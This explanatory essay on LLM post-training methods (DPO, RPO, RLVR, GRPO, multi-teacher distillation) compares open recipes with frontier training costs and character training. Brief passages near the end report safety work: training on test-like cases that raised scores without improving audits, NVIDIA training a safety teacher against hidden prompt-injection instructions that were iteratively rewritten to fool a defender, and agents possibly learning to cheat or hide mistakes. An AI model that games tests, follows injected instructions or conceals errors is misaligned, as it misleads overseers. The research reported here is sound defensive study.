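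NVIDIA changed more than the settings. In its DPO runs, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, and an improvement on one benchmark usually came with a decline on another. Part of the problem was that DPO keeps pushing two answers apart even when the rejected one is nearly as good. NVIDIA's remedy, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), gives each pair its own target:

loss = D[ β·ρ(chosen) − β·ρ(rejected) ‖ η·( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) ]

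As before, ρ measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model, and r is the reward model's score. NVIDIA set the scale η to 1 in its runs. D measures the distance between the two sides and equals zero when they match. In the moon-landing example, the margin between the answers had reached 0.5. If the reward model scored the chosen answer only 0.2 higher than the other, RPO would shrink the margin to 0.2.

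DPO barely changed Nemotron-4's IFEval score, from 61.4 to 61.7. The first round of RPO then raised it to 78.2, but RPO used 300,000 preference pairs and DPO only 160,000, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain. Like university groups at the time, NVIDIA was repairing DPO's loss. It notes that RPO is related to several academic methods, including IPO.

With Llama 3.1, influence ran both ways between Meta and outside research groups. The model's preference loss, DPO, came from Stanford. Its repeated rounds of annotation and training, which open groups had largely not reproduced, came from Meta's own Llama 2. Meta's practical reasons for choosing DPO over PPO would have applied even if Zephyr had never existed. The nonprofit Ai2 then used Meta's finished models as the standard for Tülu 3 to beat.

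In a 2024 post in Interconnects, Lambert warned readers not to fixate on which algorithm each company used. He thought companies chose mainly for simplicity, since their post-training teams were new and building systems from separate parts. A member of the Llama 3 team told him that the simple loop had also "performed best empirically". This supports the view that companies and open groups liked DPO for the same reasons. Open research supplied the method and the first convincing public demonstrations, but no published record shows that the demonstrations led Meta or NVIDIA to choose it.

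OpenAI added DPO to its commercial fine-tuning service in December 2024 under the name "preference fine-tuning", more than a year after Zephyr used it. By then anyone could run DPO on an open-weight model with free software, so OpenAI may have been responding to customers who already knew the method. The service is evidence that DPO had become a standard product, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trains its own assistants with DPO.

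### Rejection sampling and verifiable rewards

Companies led the adoption of rejection sampling. Meta used it at scale in 2023, and Apple and Alibaba followed in 2024, while Ai2 tried it for Tülu 3 and left it out. Alibaba didn't necessarily get the idea from Meta. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* cites a 2023 paper by Yuan and colleagues for its math data, and a company with a capable model and a way to check the model's answers could easily think of keeping the correct ones.

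Verifiable rewards look more like parallel development. In June 2024, five months before Tülu 3, NVIDIA was already using programs to check Nemotron-4's answers to grade-school math, competition math and instructions with testable requirements. Ai2 chose the same three kinds of task for RLVR. NVIDIA used the results to label preference pairs, with a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, while Ai2 used its results as rewards in reinforcement learning.

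Alibaba combined the same components differently in Qwen 2.5. For math, code, logic and instruction following, it had the SFT model answer new prompts, sorted the answers by running code or matching known solutions, and trained with DPO on about 150,000 pairs. Alibaba reasoned that reward models are poor at assessing math and code, so it was better to prepare reliable pairs in advance. It then ran GRPO against a reward model that judged qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. Tülu 3 instead used DPO for judged preferences and reinforcement learning for checked answers. Alibaba released the Qwen 2.5 models two months before Tülu 3 and the full report a few weeks after it, so neither team is likely to have copied the other's arrangement.

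The later move to large-scale reinforcement learning followed DeepSeek-R1, as Lambert himself says, so Ai2 deserves little of the credit for it. Ai2's influence is easier to see in the vocabulary and the data. The Apertus team calls its own reinforcement learning stage RLVR. Of the 349,300 prompts in that stage, 80,000 test instruction following, with requirements drawn from IFEval and from IFTrain, a newer set by Pyatkin and colleagues.

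GRPO spread from one company to another before open groups widely adopted it. Alibaba was already using DeepSeek's algorithm for Qwen 2.5 in 2024. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a more recent method for combining specialist models, has followed a similar path. Lambert and Timbers trace its use in DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra to MiMo Flash V2, a Chinese model from January 2026. MiMo's developers used about six specialists. DeepSeek used more than ten in April, as did NVIDIA in June. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 used other methods. The lineage from MiMo is partly an inference from publication dates, but it includes no university or nonprofit recipe.

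### How reliable are participants' histories?

Lambert's dates for DPO's slow start match the releases of Zephyr and Tülu 2. In his lecture, he also writes that these models "opened the floodgates of post-training research". He worked on both, so he has a stake in that claim, but the many later papers that reused Zephyr's setup support it. Those papers are evidence about research, though, and give little indication of what persuaded companies.

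His 2024 account of the new industry recipe deserves extra weight because it was unflattering to his own side. He credited companies with defining the recipe and criticized open groups for concentrating on supervised fine-tuning. The post also repeats rumors about OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data, but those rumors are much weaker evidence.

Retrospective summaries tend to make the history look neater than it was. A slide by Lambert and Timbers groups Llama 3 with Tülu 3 as open recipes that established the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR in 2024, but a later slide in the same set correctly states that Llama 3 used no online reinforcement learning. Someone who read only the first slide would wrongly think Meta used RLVR, and might also think companies and open groups had agreed on the sequence by then, although Qwen 2.5 shows they hadn't.

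A larger problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from developers that release weights, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the algorithms behind their main models. Developers that release weights may be unusually familiar with open research and willing to cite it. Citations are also weak evidence of whether an open recipe influenced a developer. Meta would have cited the Stanford paper whether its engineers first heard of DPO from that paper, from Zephyr or from a colleague, and a team that borrows a setting from public code may cite nothing.

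### What would settle a claim of influence

Dated internal records could settle most of these questions. For Llama 3.1, the useful ones would be the date of Meta's first DPO run, the code and settings it started from, the message that proposed it, and the results of the comparison with PPO. If the first run took place before October 2023, Zephyr can't have prompted it. If it took place in November 2023 with Zephyr's settings file, that would be strong evidence that Zephyr influenced Meta. If it took place later with different settings, the date and settings would prove nothing without the message explaining why someone wanted to try DPO.

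Even a message that mentioned Zephyr would not show whether Meta would have tried DPO without it. Notes on the alternatives Meta was considering would help, because a team that had already scheduled a DPO test needed less persuading than one that planned to stay with PPO.

It is easier to show that a developer borrowed data than that it borrowed a method. The Apertus developers published their preference pairs, the candidate answers and the names of their sources, so anyone can compare their prompts with Olmo 3's. If a developer releases its data without naming the sources, outsiders can search it for prompts that match those in open recipes, as they already search training data for leaked test questions.

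## How large is the gap between open recipes and frontier training?

By late 2026, open-weight models from Chinese companies could do much of the work that people pay frontier labs for. The universities and nonprofits that publish full recipes had far less money than those companies or the frontier labs. How far they were behind the frontier labs depends on whether one compares test scores, money and compute, human data, or knowledge of methods.

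### Test scores

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, judged the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that had made Anthropic's revenue soar. They contrasted these models with DeepSeek-R1, which they said nobody used for economically valuable work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that frontier abilities reach open models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year.

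Both comparisons concern open-weight models. Fully open models also have to catch up with open-weight ones, as two releases a few weeks apart show. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2-Flash scored 94.1 on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), while Ai2's fully open Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow unfamiliar instructions, Olmo was slightly ahead, at 68.1 to 66.7. Each developer tested its own model, and MiMo is much larger, with 309 billion parameters (15 billion active for any one token) to Olmo's 32 billion. A fully open recipe could therefore match a strong company model at following unfamiliar instructions, a skill the recipe's developers had worked on, while trailing badly on competition math.

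### Money and compute

In early 2025, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that post-training cost over $1 million for Tülu 3 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1. He based these estimates mainly on staff numbers and data costs, and warned that computing costs would push the company figures higher.

Spending at the frontier has since grown sharply. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers. In a chart that Lambert showed at Cornell University on November 20, 2026, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls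 from 67% to 7%.

Lambert credits the chart to SemiAnalysis, via the website OfficeChai, and doesn't date the original on his slide. The later quarters are estimates, and the last one hadn't ended when he spoke. The 55% is therefore an outside firm's projection, not a figure from either company.

The direction is easier to believe than the exact shares. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. But this report comes from the same firm, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI, working from media reports, concluded that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, not final training runs or customers. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count those experiments as pretraining or post-training, and the shares depend on that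 choice.

If the 55% applied to Anthropic alone, it would come to about $5.5 billion in one quarter, thousands of times Lambert's minimum for Tülu 3. The comparison is crude because the larger sum includes research as well as finished models. Chip counts suggest a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips in 2025, while Ai2's longest reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs.

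### Why long tasks cost so much

The reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 needed one short answer per attempt and a program to check it. Frontier labs now also train models as agents, which read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. Lambert's talk includes Microsoft's figures for a million training attempts from a single day:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
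| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

GRPO needs several attempts at each problem. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest open model, describes using 16. At the median duration, 16 attempts take about 25 hours of total running time for a software problem and less than two hours for a math problem. The attempts can run in parallel, but each occupies hardware. The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so fewer long attempts fit in a chip's memory at once. Tülu 3 cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, while NVIDIA allowed up to 192,000 when training its software specialist.

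Each attempt also needs its own isolated computer, where the model can break things safely. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 of these at a time for MiMo-V2-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that manages hundreds of thousands. Preparing them takes substantial engineering. Xiaomi's automatic setup succeeded for only 70% of the software projects it tried. NVIDIA had to delete each project's later history and block downloads from GitHub, because otherwise the model could look up the fix.

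Many valuable tasks, such as writing a business report, have no answer that a program can check. A model has to grade each attempt against written criteria, so the developer must also pay for the computing used in grading. DeepSeek uses the model in training as its own grader and trains its grading with reinforcement learning too. Monitoring adds a further cost, and Lambert cites OpenAI's figure of about 20% on top of the inference being monitored.

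### Human data

AI feedback nearly eliminated one cost advantage that companies had. Lambert estimated in early 2025 that a human preference label cost $5 to $20 and an AI label less than a cent. Tülu 3 used no purchased human data.

Frontier labs have since begun paying for reinforcement learning tasks that are harder to replace. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Xu Chao's Chinese news account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, reports that the labs' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026 and that a single high-quality software task can cost more than $10,000. These are second-hand estimates. At that price, $1 million would buy fewer than 100 such tasks.

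Automation is a cheaper substitute. Xiaomi made 90,000 coding tasks from real GitHub issues, using the projects' own tests to check the model's work. At $10,000 each, the tasks would have cost $900 million. DeepSeek reports that its model graders needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. The labs buying expensive tasks could find out whether a model learns much more from them than from automated ones, but open groups can't afford the comparison.

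### Many teachers and one student

The methods are more open. The most important new one of 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), is public, including its formulas. Training one model on many skills at once can improve one skill while making another worse, and MOPD addresses this problem. NVIDIA adds that as the number of tasks grows, each skill gets only a few examples per batch.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure that Xiaomi used:

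1. Supervised fine-tuning on broad data produces a shared starting model.
2. The developer makes several copies and trains each with reinforcement learning on one domain, such as math or software. These specialists become the teachers and don't change again.
3. Another copy, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt.
4. The teacher for that domain reads the student's answer and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. The teacher writes nothing.
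5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

At each position, the loss is

loss = Σ π(v) · log( π(v) / π_T(v) )

where π(v) is the student's probability for token v, π_T(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the same KL divergence that kept InstructGPT close to its SFT model, with a specialist in place of the SFT model. Researchers call it "reverse" because it weights tokens by the student's probabilities, whereas imitating a teacher's answers weights them by the teacher's.

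Suppose the student is explaining the moon landing and has written "People built a special". For the next word, it gives "rocket" a probability of 60%, "vessel" 30% and "module" 10%. A teacher trained to write for children gives the same words 80%, 15% and 5%.

loss = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105

Xiaomi and NVIDIA use an estimate that takes less compute, based only on the token the student generated. That token's advantage is log( π_T / π ), so "rocket" gets +0.29 and "vessel" gets −0.69. MOPD can therefore correct one bad word in a good answer, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Because the student trains on text it generated, it also gets guidance in the situations its mistakes lead to, which might never appear in a teacher's polished answers.

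DeepSeek found the one-token estimate noisy and prone to instability, so it compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Storing these probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed. Ma and colleagues also tested using only the teacher's most likely tokens. This method needs a correction. Without one, each listed token's contribution to the loss is lowest when the student gives it only 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability.

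### Does it work?

Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to compare ways of combining three specialists, in math, instruction following and software. They scored each combination on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting model and 1 means matching each specialist in its own domain.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
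| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

MOPD had the best average score but came first on only two of the five benchmarks. Its performance on software tasks plateaued after about 30,000 examples, while training on all domains together needed 150,000 or more to get close to that level. The 30,000 figure apparently excludes the examples used to train the specialists, so the difference in total training examples is smaller.

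Most of the team worked at Xiaomi, and its results for MiMo-V2-Flash look better than those in the company's original report. The later paper covers only specialists trained with reinforcement learning, and the student trails any teacher by at most 2.2 points. The original report also includes web browsing, where the student scored 45.4 and its teacher 51.7, and creative writing, where the score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two later NVIDIA models, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so there was no single best moment to stop.

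Several companies have adopted MOPD anyway. DeepSeek used it for V4 to replace its earlier stage of training on all domains together. NVIDIA ran it twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra, training new specialists from the improved student before the second round. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Lambert also includes OpenAI's latest GPT models in his list, but his slide cites no source for this. Lambert and Timbers note that Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 are exceptions.

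Xiaomi's contribution was to combine several teachers. Ma and colleagues attribute distillation on a student model's own answers to earlier single-teacher work, such as MiniLLM. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the choices that still differ between companies' versions, including how to weight the teachers and what to do when they conflict.

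An open group can read all of this and still struggle to use it, because each teacher needs its own tasks and reinforcement learning run. Some knowledge also stays inside companies. In *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, a collection of podcast quotations, Lambert compares a real training recipe to "a long sequence of complex buttons that you have to push". He also argues that researchers' skill and a company's organization can multiply a model's quality. That would be hard to verify from outside, but it fits the wide spread of scores that the Tülu 3 team got from a single method.

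### Training character

Open recipes are probably furthest behind in training a model's character and values. Anthropic has written a constitution that explains how its model Claude should act and why. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reported that training older Claude models on documents about this constitution reduced misbehavior, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to nearly zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

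*Open Character Training* (2025) is the closest open equivalent, and it uses the standard tools of open post-training. It starts with hand-written constitutions for 11 personas, generates preference pairs from each constitution and trains on them with DPO. It then fine-tunes the model on synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. The paper tests this method on three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, made by Meta, Alibaba and Google.

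Both approaches start from a written description of the character and use synthetic text to instill it. The open project gives other researchers a method they can repeat on small models with many personas. But it started with models that companies had already trained as assistants, so some of its results may depend on earlier training that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic could also check whether good behavior carried over to very different situations, which matters more for safety than whether a model maintains a persona.

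Anthropic's result is a problem especially for open groups, because they usually choose recipes by benchmark scores. A team could train on examples that resemble a safety test, see its score rise and release a model that behaves no better in other situations. *Nathan Lambert*, a page about the projects he supervises at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, proposes a test of whether a model in training is learning to follow any given specification of its behavior. Open groups would need something like that before they could compare character-training recipes as easily as they compare versions of DPO.

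Companies have started to include safety in MOPD. Xiaomi trained a specialist safety model for MiMo-V2-Flash. NVIDIA trained its safety teacher to resist instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads, such as a résumé or a support ticket. To make the training examples difficult, another model kept rewriting each hidden instruction until the instruction fooled a defending model.

### Who is left to write open recipes?

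Ai2 lost several leading people. Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive and now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, where he is building the company's own frontier models, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft has hired more former Ai2 researchers for the same team. Lambert left to found Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for post-training research. In the spring, Hugging Face listed Trillium with one team member.

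Ai2 has kept releasing work since the departures. In October 2026, it said that it was pretraining the next Olmo, and it has published the software for training models of that design. Google reproduced the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B on its own chips with its own software, which was a demanding test of whether the published recipe was complete. On November 30, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with checkpoints saved throughout training. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* described a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments and released with its data and code.

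These models are small, which suits Ai2's aim of helping scientists study how training works. Ai2 is still receiving funding, though not necessarily for post-training. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a climate model.

NVIDIA has taken over part of the role that Ai2 and Hugging Face played in 2023. It publishes detailed reports and training data that other researchers use. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) built its 4-billion-parameter teacher from about 14 million of NVIDIA's fine-tuning examples and 77,000 of its reinforcement learning problems. Some of those problems used instructions from Ai2's earlier open work. NVIDIA in turn relies on other open models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers to 3.7 million math examples, and GLM-5 wrote answers for the chat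 data.

NVIDIA sells the chips people need to train and run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep publishing recipes. As long as that reason lasts, NVIDIA is probably a steadier source than a grant-funded nonprofit. It also means that the company's product plans determine which parts of post-training outsiders can study at scale.

### Is the gap widening?

Lambert thinks that complete frontier post-training is "rapidly becoming less accessible", as pretraining was in early 2023. He thinks enough funding and commitment could solve this. He runs a nonprofit that would benefit from such funding, but the cost figures support him. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dylan Patel*, 2026) that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expects their share to grow.

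Open work may not collapse, because universities can build on models that companies have already trained. In 2023, LLaMA's weights spared them the cost of pretraining. Companies now release models that have also been through expensive reinforcement learning, sometimes with the data, and universities can start from those without paying for the earlier stages. However, this depends on companies continuing to release them.

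Most users need a good model at a reasonable price and have no use for its training data, so open weights already meet many of their needs. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The Fireworks figure comes from its own funding announcement and is more recent than OpenAI's, so the comparison favors Fireworks, but it is still good evidence that many businesses find open models adequate. Dylan Patel puts China's share of new compute below 10%, so the companies behind GLM and Kimi evidently got this far without matching American spending.

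The two views conflict less than they seem, because most of the strong open-weight models that people use didn't come from fully open recipes. Users can be only months behind the frontier while researchers who want to repeat the training fall further behind every year. How much that matters for alignment research depends on the behavior being studied. A laboratory with a few GPUs can still trace a small model's sycophancy to its preference data, but it can't yet rerun the training of an agent that works for an hour and a half at a time. If that training teaches the agent to cheat or hide its mistakes, outsiders will have to study the finished model.
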